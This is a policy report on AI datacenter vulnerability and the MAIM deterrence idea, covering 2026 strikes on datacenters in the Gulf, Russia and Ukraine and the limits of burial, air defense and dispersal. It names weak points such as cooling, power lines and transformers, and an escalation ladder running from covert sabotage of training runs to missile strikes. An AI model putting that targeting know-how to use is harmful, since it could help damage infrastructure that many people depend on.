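# Hardening, Dispersal and Remote Siting of AI Datacenters: Effects on Mutual Vulnerability

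## What does it mean for AI datacenters to be mutually vulnerable?

An AI datacenter is a building or campus that houses the specialized chips companies use to train and run AI models. Since 2025, some strategists have argued that rival states restrain one another in AI development because each could disable the other's largest datacenters. That would be a case of mutual vulnerability, which means each rival can destroy or disable something vital to the other, and both know it.

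Governments and companies can change this exposure. They can make a site harder to damage, for instance by burying it or defending it against air attack (hardening). They can also spread the computing over many sites so that losing a few does not stop the work (dispersal), or build far from population centers (remote siting). Strategists disagree about whether such measures make a rivalry safer. They had a similar disagreement during the Cold War, when many saw missile defense as destabilizing the nuclear balance and protected retaliatory forces as stabilizing it.

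### Why so much computing sits in a few places

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI datacenters through satellite images and permits, counts buildings as one datacenter if they share an owner or operator and stand close together, usually less than 10 km apart. The largest on its list is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Its chips have the combined computing power of about 1.475 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that Epoch uses as its unit. Its computing hardware can draw 1,246 megawatts, compared with an average of about 800 megawatts for the city of San Diego, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

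Epoch AI tracks 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of computing hardware, and the five biggest hold about 28% of that. These are estimates, and Epoch expects about four in five of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, but errors of that size would not erase the concentration. The record for computing capacity at a single site has also doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch's count, and Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

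Companies concentrate AI chips at large sites for mostly practical reasons. Chips that train a model together have to exchange data quickly, so engineers pack them tightly. A standard Nvidia rack, a little over two meters tall, holds 72 AI chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary datacenter, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Only some places can supply electricity on that scale, and a company that secures a gigawatt at one of them has good reason to fill the site. It then needs one set of permits instead of several, and it avoids running a training job over long-distance links, which add points of failure. However, splitting the work across sites lets a company use spare power wherever it finds some.

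In *Data Center Warfare* (Modern War Institute, 2026), Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College describe datacenters as large, fixed, costly sites that depend on local power, water and data lines, each of which an enemy can attack separately. Datacenters are also hard to hide, because the chillers or cooling towers that remove their heat stand outside, where satellites can see them. Epoch often works out a site's power from its visible cooling equipment, and a foreign intelligence service can presumably do at least as well.

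The cost of exploiting this is less certain. In April 2025 the consultancy Gladstone AI described an attack costing as little as $20,000 that could knock a $2 billion datacenter offline for six months to a year. But Gladstone redacted the details, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, so outsiders can't check the figure. Whatever the exact cost, the loss of a few hard-to-replace components can keep an expensive site offline for months.

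### The argument for restraint through sabotage

The argument about mutual vulnerability assumes that a state might attack a datacenter to stop a rival from finishing what it is building. A state at war might instead hit a datacenter to hurt its owner and everyone who relies on it, as it might hit a port or a refinery. Vogt and Kollars interpret Iran's 2026 strikes on datacenters in the Gulf largely in this second way.

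Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made that argument in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they proposed the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, for a deterrence regime in which rivals respond to a state's bid for AI dominance with sabotage. They argued that the leading AI powers were already in this position.

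Their argument starts from the fear of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone possessed it might quickly develop weapons that no rival could match, and might even find a way around other countries' nuclear deterrents. Promises would do little to reassure rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, observe that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances of peaceful use. Rivals also have reason to fear the project if it goes badly, because a developer that lost control of the system would endanger everyone, including its own allies.

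Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the decisive lead to come from an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research on their own and each generation builds the next. A lead of a few months could then grow until nobody can close it. If they are right, a state can respond effectively only while its rival is still building the system.

Hendrycks and Khoja think states clearly have the means to sabotage each other's AI projects. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in datacenters so large and hot that their owners cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax. The supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough that a powerful state could block them for months or years. If rivals have both the motive and the means, each state should expect sabotage to defeat its own bid for dominance, so it holds back, or at least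 avoids the most alarming methods.

The proponents arrange degrees of sabotage on an escalation ladder. The lowest step is espionage, which shows a state how far its rival has got. Next comes covert sabotage, such as quietly spoiling a training run, and then open cyberattacks on a datacenter or its power supply. Missile strikes on datacenters are near the top, as a last resort. A maiming attack is any attack, from covert sabotage upward, that aims to disable a rival's AI project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a similar ladder and includes the destruction of chip supply chains among its extreme steps. The gradation matters because a state can use a mild attack early on to make its limits fairly clear to a rival when talks have failed to do so.

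MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could answer an attack by destroying the other. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that MAIM instead relies on preemption, in which a rival disrupts an AI project because it looks threatening, even if nobody has attacked first. The deterrent can work even if the victim never learns who disrupted its project.

In the Cold War, nuclear missiles were the threat and cities were the hostages, but in an AI rivalry the largest datacenters are both. Hardening a datacenter therefore protects a weapon and a hostage together, which complicates every comparison with the Cold War later in this report.

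Barnett and Scher are unsure that a regime based on mutual vulnerability is likely or stable. They argue that how much restraint it would produce depends on how well states can see into each other's projects, how able they are to sabotage them, and the "breakout time" a state would need to advance secretly past the accepted level. Protecting a datacenter directly affects rivals' ability to sabotage it, and a site that is underground or otherwise concealed may also be harder to see into.

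The vulnerability is also unequal. The United States has more of the large sites than any other country, and a state with little computing of its own can threaten sabotage without risking much in return. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves worry that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

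### What MAIM's proponents say about protection

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are wary of protecting datacenters because their whole argument depends on these sites being exposed. They compare fortified datacenters to the missile defenses that the United States and the Soviet Union limited by treaty in 1972, and warn that even rumors of hardening could cause fear. They propose that states reach formal understandings not to fortify datacenters, so that no state has to guess whether a rival is preparing to make its AI project invulnerable.

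Yet the same paper recommends remote siting. Moving a datacenter into the countryside is also a way of preparing for an attack, but the two recommendations are consistent because fortification and remote siting affect the attacker's threat differently. Fortification makes a maiming attack less likely to succeed. Remote siting, as its proponents conceive it, leaves the attack just as likely to succeed but reduces the number of bystanders it would kill. This preserves the threat and arguably makes it more believable, because a government may be more willing to strike an isolated datacenter than one beside a city.

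Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja made a slightly narrower case against hardening. They advise states to avoid hardening "in ways that could be seen as a drastic escalation", which seems to leave room for ordinary security. They also argue that a state that fortifies its projects while refusing transparency and negotiation would give its rivals ample proof of hostile aims, and that those rivals could then justifiably consider stronger steps. Even if nobody attacked, the state would have spent money and effort on fortification that it could have put into research.

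It is hard to say where ordinary security ends. Barnett and Scher write that a sabotage regime would require an awkward middle level of security, strong enough to keep terrorists and other non-state groups from stealing a model but weak enough that rival governments can still observe and interfere. They also ask, as a research question, whether states could agree to prohibit datacenters in bunkers or on submarines, but they do not offer a worked-out proposal.

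There is some tension in the proponents' position. If large datacenters cannot go underground, understandings against burying them would require no sacrifice and achieve little. Such understandings are worth negotiating only if a sufficiently determined state could bury its datacenters or protect them in some other way. In that case, the exposure MAIM depends on is partly a choice and could end. It might also end unintentionally. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper cautiously open to deterrence, predicts that more efficient algorithms, better hardware and progress in distributed training will eventually make big datacenters unnecessary for frontier work.

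### Four ways to reduce exposure

The protective measures work in four ways. A site can withstand a hit, its defenders can intercept the weapon, or its owner can increase the number of targets or move the site away from populated areas. Hardening covers the first two. Each approach works against some attacks but does little against others.

| Approach | Effect on an attacker | What it leaves largely untouched |
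|---|---|---|
| Resist a hit (burial, reinforced structures, backup systems) | A missile or drone that arrives does less damage | Cyberattacks, disloyal insiders, blocked supplies of chips and parts |
| Intercept it (air defense) | Fewer missiles and drones arrive | Cyberattacks, saboteurs on the ground, insiders, blocked supplies |
| Multiply the targets (dispersal) | Destroying one site achieves less | Malicious code that spreads through shared software, blocked supplies |
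| Move away (remote siting) | A strike kills fewer bystanders | Nearly every kind of attack on the site itself |

Burying a datacenter doesn't fully protect it, even against missiles, because its cooling equipment has to reach the open air and its power lines usually come from elsewhere. Backup systems only partly make up for this. The plans for one datacenter in Anthropic's Project Rainier include 238 emergency diesel generators, but Epoch AI notes that US pollution rules effectively limit diesel to short-term use at this scale. These generators are therefore better suited to a blackout than to a prolonged attack on the grid.

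Some people who think about military and government data favor dispersal. In *Gathering Clouds*, Herzinger (2026) defines it as deliberate distribution across places and jurisdictions to prevent concentration and make targeting harder. He argues that a single datacenter remains a fixed target however well its owner defends it. Herzinger works for Microsoft, which sells distributed cloud services, and he discloses this interest. His main concern is keeping government and military services running, and these can move between sites more easily than a large training run can. He also argues that, with today's long-range weapons, no datacenter can rely on remoteness alone for safety.

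These four approaches do little to stop a spy or malicious code. Good cybersecurity helps with both, but it cannot stop a missile. *Against racing to AGI* considers what would happen if frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, perhaps because AI systems found and fixed the weaknesses. Deterrence would then rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. A state might wrongly conclude that its rival was training a hidden system at a particular site and, with no milder option left, attack the site at the risk of nuclear escalation.

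The paper adds that even partial success could produce this, for example if only some rivals lost the ability to sabotage. It also questions whether cyberattacks are much of a substitute for missiles today, because they have rarely done severe, targeted damage, even in wars between capable states. If so, even before anyone protects their datacenters, the lower part of the escalation ladder may be weaker than MAIM's proponents assume.

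The effect of a protective measure depends on which attacks it rules out, as well as how many. Burying a datacenter that has poor network security rules out missile strikes but leaves a rival quieter methods, such as cyberattacks. If a datacenter has excellent network security but sits in a thin-walled building, a rival that wants to stop it has only violent means left.

Protecting a datacenter makes it harder to attack, but it is harder to work out whether this removes a restraint on the state that owns it or a temptation for that state's rival. A government whose AI project no one can stop may feel free to rush ahead, which is what MAIM's proponents fear. But an exposed datacenter also invites attack, especially in a crisis, when a rival may see one inexpensive strike as its last chance to avoid falling behind for good.

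## Have datacenters been attacked, and how have their owners responded?

Iran, Russia and Ukraine struck datacenters in 2026, each during a war that had already begun. Fairly small weapons did lasting damage. The United Arab Emirates and Russia are considering bunkers, air defenses and dispersed sites, though most of this is still being planned.

### Iran's strikes in the Gulf

After war with the United States and Israel broke out in February, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In March its drones struck two datacenters in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. All three belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing and storage to other companies. Jabbour's *When data centres become targets* describes this as the first time in modern conflict that an attacker openly targeted large commercial datacenters. Iranian state media presented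 the strikes as blows to the enemy's technological infrastructure.

AWS told customers that besides the damage from the explosions, the strikes had interrupted power and set off fire suppression systems, which caused water damage, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. On September 11, six months after the strikes, AWS's website still listed its services in the region as disrupted, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

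That same month, AWS concluded that it could not restore the data and resources that customers had kept only at two of the three sites. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or copying data they could still reach.

Cloud companies usually guard against breakdowns by spreading work over several sites in the same region. Jabbour points out that this fails when an attacker can reach several sites at once. The obvious alternative was to move the work abroad, but at least one insurance platform in the UAE needed regulators' approval first, because local rules require insurers to keep their data in the country.

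Iran has since threatened a much larger target. In April, its armed forces released a video warning that they might attack Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI datacenter under construction near Abu Dhabi. The video included a map of the site's location, which was not public at the time. Two people familiar with the matter later confirmed to Reuters that the map was correct. The site is close to Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had been targeted by Iran during the war. In October, Iran's security chief warned that datacenters and the subsea cables serving them would be targets if fighting resumed.

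### The UAE's revised plans

Stargate UAE is the first phase of a 5-gigawatt campus that the Emirati AI company G42 is building with American partners, including OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. The original plan put the whole project on one site of about 26 square kilometers. Anonymous sources told Reuters that Emirati officials began reviewing that plan soon after Iran started firing on the Gulf states.

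Four of the six expected the campus to become a network of datacenters spread across the country, and said officials were considering air defenses and some underground construction. Three said planners were adding drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment to the design. Another mentioned blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

Two people said that officials might put some facilities inside mountains to hold the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The UAE is mostly flat desert but has mountains in the north and northeast. If this account is right, government records would get the strongest protection, and most of the computing for AI could well stay above ground.

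The first phase should go ahead largely as planned, with some changes to protect it from air attack. It will have a capacity of 1 gigawatt when complete, and its first 200 megawatts were due to come online in 2026. When Reuters published its report in September, no official had announced the new sites, bunkers or interceptors. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan or how the changes would affect costs and schedules. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the project's details.

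### Datacenter strikes between Russia and Ukraine

In July 2026 a Russian strike damaged a major datacenter in Kyiv, and several local internet providers had to suspend some or all of their services, according to Antoniuk's *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (2026). Russia struck more Ukrainian datacenters from mid-September, disrupting internet access and television broadcasts. Russia's defense ministry said the datacenters hit on the night before October 11 served Ukraine's military, according to *Russian Forces Hit Data Centers Used by Ukraine's Military* (2026), published by the state outlet Sputnik.

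Ukraine responded by attacking datacenters in Russia. *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (Fortune, 2026), an Associated Press story, gives the dates of the first five attacks in the table, and *Russia's tax service runs on two key data centers* (Zoria, 2026) describes the sixth. The capacity figure for Kaluga comes from the Ukrainian company that made the drones, quoted in *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (Xinhua, 2026).

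| Date in October 2026 | Location | Owner | What the site does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Sasovo, Ryazan region | Yandex, Russia's leading internet company | Held two of Yandex's three AI supercomputers |
| 9 | Kaluga | Yandex | Its largest datacenter, with a design capacity of 63 megawatts |
| 11 | Vladimir | Yandex | Runs part of its online services |
| 14 | Balakovo, Saratov region | Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank | Still under construction; due to host Russia's largest supercomputer from 2027 |
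| 18 | St. Petersburg | The social network VKontakte | Serves the network |
| Night of 22–23 | Gorodets, Nizhny Novgorod region | Federal Tax Service | One of the service's two main datacenters, with tax records and other state registers |

The disruption affected banking, online shopping, navigation, ride-hailing and Yandex's AI chatbots. Some courts reportedly postponed hearings. People with diabetes lost access to apps that monitor their blood glucose, according to a headline from the Russian investigative outlet The Insider.

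The facilities that Ukraine hit in October held roughly 11% of Russia's datacenter capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). By November 11 their owners had restored most services, but the newspaper Kommersant reported that full repairs could take up to six months. Yandex recovered about 97% of its cloud customers' data and permanently lost the rest. It blamed critical equipment damage and those customers' lack of backups on its platform, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). AWS's customers in the Gulf had fared similarly.

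Yandex had practiced for the loss of any one of its six datacenters, but then it lost three in four days. Spare capacity sized for a single accident is not enough against an enemy who picks the targets and keeps attacking. Russian air defenses also did not stop the drones, for reasons that remained unclear. Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group told the Associated Press that Russia has too much territory for its air defenses to cover.

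Sberbank's services kept running after the Balakovo strike, but the site was unfinished and probably had few services to interrupt. It is therefore unfair to Yandex to conclude, as some commentators did, that Sberbank had protected itself better.

What happened to the AI hardware matters most for the argument about deterrence. Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) reports Yandex's statement that the attacks did not damage its three supercomputers, which it uses to train language models. Yandex says it has moved them and is setting them up at new sites. A person close to the company told Forbes Russia that the three machines work independently, so they do not need to be in one place.

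Ten days before Yandex announced the move, the Council on Foreign Relations expected the strikes to set back Russian AI, because the machines use American chips that Russia could not easily replace. Yandex has an interest in playing down its losses, but if its account is accurate, the strikes interrupted its AI training without destroying the expensive chips. A datacenter can therefore be out of action for months while its chips run elsewhere, at least when there are few enough chips to move.

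### Russia's protective measures

Russian officials and companies had started to worry about the country's datacenters before October. In late August President Vladimir Putin signed a decree that lets the government temporarily take over critical infrastructure whose operators fail to protect it properly, including from drones. The head of the hosting company RUVDS told Kommersant that some datacenter operators were already strengthening defenses around their outdoor equipment. As early as 2023, some companies had considered moving data from around Moscow to sites east of the Ural Mountains. The damage at Sasovo still occurred, about six weeks after the decree.

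In late October the Digital Development Ministry approved recommendations for protecting datacenters. Heins (2026), in *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes*, and The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026) both describe them from Kommersant's reporting. The ministry sorts critical datacenters into three categories:

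- K1 covers strategic sites whose loss could disrupt key government functions for an hour or more.
- K2 covers sites that support important regional or industry-wide systems, where an outage could last four hours or more.
- K3 covers corporate datacenters whose failure would mainly hurt the company itself.

The ministry recommends placing strategic datacenters that are still under construction underground or in bunkers. It recommends that operators of existing sites make them harder to see from the air, reinforce their structures, and add electronic warfare equipment and drone defenses. It also wants the protective structures to keep cooling, power and server halls running, which is sensible given what happened to AWS. These recommendations are not evidence that anyone has built a bunker, but operators had begun installing anti-drone netting. The full set of measures could raise operators'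 prices by as much as 10%.

Mines are attractive sites for datacenters because they are already excavated. On October 16 the governor of Kemerovo, a coal-mining region in Siberia, proposed putting datacenters in worked-out open-pit mines and quarries, with green parks on top as camouflage, according to Slashdot's *Ukraine's Drone Strikes Spur Hasty Russian Plans For Underground Data Centers* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica.

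The state-owned telecoms company Rostelecom also plans to build underground datacenters and is in talks about one with the mining company Nornickel, according to unnamed sources who spoke to the newspaper Vedomosti. Meduza's *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers* (2026) summarizes the Vedomosti report. The sources thought that going underground would protect against drones and certain missile strikes. But one source at Rostelecom described burial as only the last of three levels of protection, after keeping copies of the data at a backup site and spreading computing and services over several distant locations.

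The measures Russia adopted fastest mostly followed that order. Yandex Cloud opened sites at undisclosed locations and made backups the default for its customers, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. On November 2 Putin required datacenter operators to hold 10% of their capacity in reserve for the state. His decree also lets a government commission, in consultation with the security service, authorize the use of foreign datacenters.

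By mid-November, Russian cloud servers were about 90% full and companies were turning to Kazakhstan, according to *Russian companies are allegedly looking abroad for data centers* (Udinmwen, 2026). This was a reversal, because Russia had spent years forcing companies to keep their data in the country.

Ukraine had already made the opposite choice by keeping critical data on servers in allied European countries, which helped limit the damage from Russian strikes. To destroy those copies from the air, Russia would have to attack a country outside the war. This may be the most effective protective measure of 2026, and it required no hardening. But it suits records and ordinary online services better than frontier AI, because a government could copy its land registry to a foreign server far more easily than it could find a spare gigawatt of AI chips abroad.

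### Were the attackers trying to hold back AI?

Iran was retaliating against American and Israeli air raids when it struck commercial cloud sites that served banks, insurers and other businesses. MAIM would instead predict strikes aimed at a rival's bid for AI dominance. Iran's October warning does resemble deterrence, since it threatened datacenters if fighting resumed. But Iran was using the datacenters as leverage in a dispute about something else, and it did not ask anyone to stop developing AI.

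Ukraine's motives are less clear. Reuters reported in *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, carried by KSL, that the October attacks appeared to target Russia's AI ambitions. The choice of targets lends this some support. Ukraine struck the site that housed most of Yandex's supercomputers and the site where Sberbank planned to install Russia's largest supercomputer. Yandex and Sberbank are Russia's two leading AI developers. The Russian internet activist Mikhail Klimarev said that the attacks put Russia "far behind in the AI race".

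Still, Ukraine described the strikes as a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian datacenters. It also targeted a social network and the tax service, neither of which is central to AI, and it had already been bombing oil refineries and online retailers' warehouses. The datacenter strikes look like part of this long campaign against the Russian economy, though Ukraine may well have seen damage to Russian AI as an added benefit.

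Even if Ukraine did intend this, it was not trying to stop Russia from reaching superintelligence first. Sberbank estimates that Russian models trail the leaders by up to nine months, while a Kremlin-aligned university puts the gap at three to five years. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes to barely affect the global AI race.

The war is also a rough test of whether mutual exposure protects datacenters. Russia and Ukraine each had datacenters within the other's reach, and each attacked the other's anyway. One possible reason is that their exposure was unequal. A former head of Yandex's Ukrainian business estimates that about 80% of Russia's datacenters are in or around Moscow, within range of Ukrainian drones, and Heins notes that Russia has trouble inflicting comparable damage on Ukraine. Perhaps Ukraine could retaliate more freely because it had less left to lose. If so,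 this is an early case of protection reducing restraint, but it is weak evidence because the two countries were already fighting a full-scale war and attacking almost everything else.

### Protection for ordinary reasons

*UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) reports that the UAE is considering underground construction for parts of Dubai's relocated main airport as well as for its AI campus. Burying part of an airport would not help win an AI race, which suggests that the owners' motive is protection from attack. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat responsible for the region, told Reuters that every country there would look for ways to reduce the risk and reassure foreign partners and investors.

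The Russian ministry ranks datacenters by how badly their loss would disrupt the state and the economy, and the public descriptions of its categories do not mention AI training. A company's training cluster that runs no public services might be placed in K3, the lowest category. The August decree also covers energy, transport and utilities, and Russian authorities have been putting anti-drone netting around electrical substations in Moscow.

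Protection is therefore likely to spread even if no government that adopts it is seeking dominance in AI, which makes it a poor signal of intent. Hendrycks and Khoja took fortification combined with secrecy as proof of hostile aims, but after 2026 many states will have an innocent reason to fortify, so that argument has to rest mainly on the secrecy.

Measures against one enemy can also work against others. Officials want to defend the Abu Dhabi campus, which will run American chips, against Iranian drones. The interceptors and scattered sites the UAE uses for this would also hinder an attack by a US rival such as China.

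### Why the lessons may not carry over to the United States and China

Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, bombed datacenters inside Russia without triggering a nuclear response. The Balakovo site is close to a nuclear power plant, which reported no damage. But the two countries had been at full-scale war for more than four years, and Ukraine had long been striking targets deep inside Russia, so the datacenter strikes extended an existing campaign. A Chinese strike on an American datacenter in peacetime, or an American strike on a Chinese one, would be a direct attack on the homeland of a nuclear power that was not yet at war. The 2026 cases don't show whether either government would dare to do this or how the other would respond.

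Iran's attacks are no better a guide. Iran has no nuclear weapons, and the AWS datacenters it hit were in the UAE and Bahrain, though an American company owned them. American forces were already bombing Iran at the time, so it had much less to fear from provoking the United States than China would today.

The sites attacked in these wars were also small compared with those of the leading AI companies. Kaluga's 63 megawatts is about a twentieth of what the computing hardware at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 can draw. The drones' maker claimed only to have disabled several of Kaluga's modules, and the effect of a similar raid on a campus the size of Colossus 2 is hard to predict. The attacker would have much more to hit, but might do a lot of damage by targeting the power supply or cooling. Distance also matters, since Ukraine can launch cheap drones at Russia from across a shared border, while an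 ocean separates China and the United States.

Finally, nobody can count how many attacks were deterred. No state is known to have bombed a datacenter in the United States or China in 2026. Fear of retaliation could explain that, or, more simply, neither government may yet have seen the other's AI projects as a reason to start a war.

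## How much protection do burial and air defense give a large AI datacenter?

Most of the weapons that hit datacenters in 2026 were drones, and the bunkers and interceptors that the UAE and Russia are considering could stop many of them. An AI campus of a gigawatt or more is much harder to protect from a superpower. Burial can keep its chips intact, but their heat still has to reach the open air or a large body of water, and air defenses work only until they run out of interceptors.

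MAIM depends on these limits. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no state can currently protect its AI project fully. They write that above-ground datacenters have no defense against hypersonic missiles. They estimate that burying a datacenter would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars. They don't break down these figures, but existing underground datacenters allow a rough check.

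### What burying a datacenter involves

*Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) reports that most underground datacenters occupy existing caves, mines or military shelters, and calls them an expensive niche. One in Stockholm uses a civil defense bunker from 1943, and one in Pennsylvania uses a former limestone mine. Reusing a space saves most of the digging, but the operator has to accept its shape and location.

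The Lefdal Mine Datacenter in western Norway, one of the larger underground datacenters, lies 700 meters inside a mountain in a former olivine mine. DCD's *Data mining* (2025) reports that customers were using 80 megawatts there in late 2025, eight years after it opened. Perhaps very little of that power goes to frontier AI. Olivia, a Norwegian research supercomputer at the site, has only 304 Nvidia AI chips.

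The Chinese internet company Tencent dug tunnels into a hill in Guizhou province and fitted the entrances with gates that meet the highest civil air defense standards, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tencent builds giant bomb shelter in remote Chinese province Guizhou*. The tunnels hold the company's most important data, but only 50,000 of the site's 300,000 servers fit inside, according to Xinhua's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023). If each server in the tunnels draws around 500 watts, the protected part of the site uses about 25 megawatts.

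| Site | Where the computing is | Power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent, Guizhou, China | One-sixth in tunnels | Roughly 25 underground, estimated from the number of servers |
| Lefdal Mine, Norway | Inside a former mine | 80 in use in late 2025; 400 if all planned phases go ahead |
| Colossus 2, United States | Above ground | 1,246 |
| Microsoft Fairwater, United States | Above ground | 2,263 planned for 2028 |

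Lefdal's current load is about a sixteenth of what Colossus 2 can draw, and even its full planned load would be less than a third.

Racks of chips account for little of the space that makes a gigawatt datacenter hard to bury. At 100 kilowatts per rack, a gigawatt of computing fills about 10,000 racks. Each stands on about half a square meter, so without aisles they would cover less than a soccer field. Aisles, pumps and electrical equipment take up far more room. Lefdal plans 200 megawatts for its present 120,000 square meters, and at that ratio a gigawatt site would need about 600,000 square meters of floor. Denser racks would reduce that area.

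A datacenter in a rock cavern needs less structural material than it would above ground because the rock serves as part of the structure, but engineers still have to support the cavern and build halls inside it. For comparison, an ordinary 100-megawatt AI datacenter uses more than 50,000 tons of concrete and structural steel, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk*.

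Burial can also protect electrical equipment that is slow to replace, such as transformers. Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW* reports that when Lefdal expanded its power supply, it put the new transformers in separate halls deep inside the mountain to keep people and drones away from them. The power lines outside remain exposed, but generating the electricity underground instead creates new problems. Gas turbines and diesel engines need air and an exhaust. A buried nuclear reactor would give off about two gigawatts of waste heat for every gigawatt of electricity, so the site would have to remove three times as much heat.

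Network links are easier to protect. Fiber-optic cables are thin, and an owner can lay several along different routes. A training run within one site also needs little outside connectivity, although a service with millions of users needs it constantly.

The most awkward step in burying a datacenter may be expanding it later. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that if a project needed ten times as many chips, adapting an underground site would be prohibitively difficult. Lefdal has spare levels to grow into and already supports 300-kilowatt racks, so burial doesn't rule out dense modern hardware. But its chief commercial officer expects that within three or four years some equipment will arrive in units three meters wide, six meters long and nearly 16 tonnes, so Lefdal is preparing wider doors and stronger floors. If an owner misjudged the size or weight of future equipment, a tunnel would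 be much harder to alter than a warehouse.

### Getting rid of the heat

Nearly all the electricity a datacenter uses turns into heat. In an AI datacenter, liquid coolant carries the heat from the chips to water, which carries it out of the building. The operator then has to release it, usually into the air. The rock around a buried datacenter can't absorb the heat for long because rock conducts heat slowly.

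Evaporating water is an efficient way to release heat. It takes about 2.45 million joules to evaporate a kilogram of water at around 20°C. A gigawatt is a billion joules per second, so removing a gigawatt by evaporation alone takes:

- 1,000,000,000 ÷ 2,450,000 ≈ 408 kilograms of water per second
- 408 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 35 million kilograms, or about 35,000 tonnes, per day

That would fill 14 Olympic swimming pools every day. The real figure would be higher, because power supplies and cooling equipment also produce heat, and operators have to drain some water to stop minerals from building up.

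The vapor has to escape through equipment that is open to the air. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Google building in Omaha whose seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, can together remove about 210 megawatts of heat. At that rate, removing a gigawatt takes about 33 towers and 66 fans.

Blowing air through tunnels could replace the cooling towers, but the site would still need large openings. If the air warmed by 15°C, the site would need about 55,000 cubic meters of it every second. Even with air moving at a brisk 10 meters per second, the shafts would need a combined opening of about 5,500 square meters, or three-quarters of a soccer field.

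Lefdal avoids evaporation by using cold water from a fjord 500 meters deep. One level has 12 heat exchangers that can each remove 7.5 megawatts of heat. Removing a gigawatt would take about 133 of them and, if the water warmed by 10°C, roughly 25 tonnes of water per second. This is probably the best way to cool a large buried site, but few places have deep cold water, abundant electricity and an empty mine.

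A site could store its heat for a limited time while the surface was under attack. An underground reservoir of a million tonnes of water would absorb a gigawatt for about 23 hours while warming by 20°C. That would be enough time to save the work and shut down in an orderly way, but a training run can last for months.

An attacker can therefore stop the work without reaching the chips. Burial still protects the most expensive part of the site. Epoch estimates that servers and networking account for $26 billion of the $38 billion cost of a gigawatt of computing.

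Yandex says it moved its surviving supercomputers to new sites, but an owner could hardly move a gigawatt of chips out from under a mountain. The length of the interruption would depend on how fast the owner could replace the equipment outside. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, delivery times for transformers have grown from under a year to more than four years. An owner that kept spare transformers and cooling equipment underground could presumably recover much sooner. Stockpiling spares might shorten an interruption as much as another 50 meters of rock would, though it gets little attention in the debate over MAIM.

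### Can a buried datacenter stay secret?

Satellites can still see the cooling equipment when the halls are buried. Epoch also identifies datacenters by their backup generators and electrical substations. Land clearing is visible even in free, low-resolution satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* proposes using such images to independently check what companies and permits disclose, and to help monitor future AI agreements.

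Digging leaves evidence too. For a facility with 600,000 square meters of floor and five-meter ceilings, builders would have to remove and dispose of about 3 million cubic meters of rock. Using an existing mine would avoid most of this digging. Construction also requires many workers, any of whom might talk about the project. About 3,000 people were working at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, in July 2025.

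Still, detection isn't certain. Lefdal blends into the rock face and uses a fjord for cooling. Standard AWS buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's AI chips. Epoch expects that design to become less practical as chips draw more power. Epoch estimates that its database covers only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. Most of the gap is probably due to smaller sites and Epoch's limited staff, and intelligence agencies have better tools. But the gap suggests that a state could hide a datacenter that draws tens of megawatts far more easily than one that draws a gigawatt.

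Burial also hides some details of a site that everyone knows exists. A rival could roughly estimate the site's power use from its cooling towers, but could not tell which chips are inside or how deep the halls are. Even the power estimate can be wrong. Epoch once misidentified the type of cooling equipment at Microsoft's Fairwater site and got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for one building. A government deciding whether to attack would face similar errors, and would have fewer ways to correct them if the site were underground.

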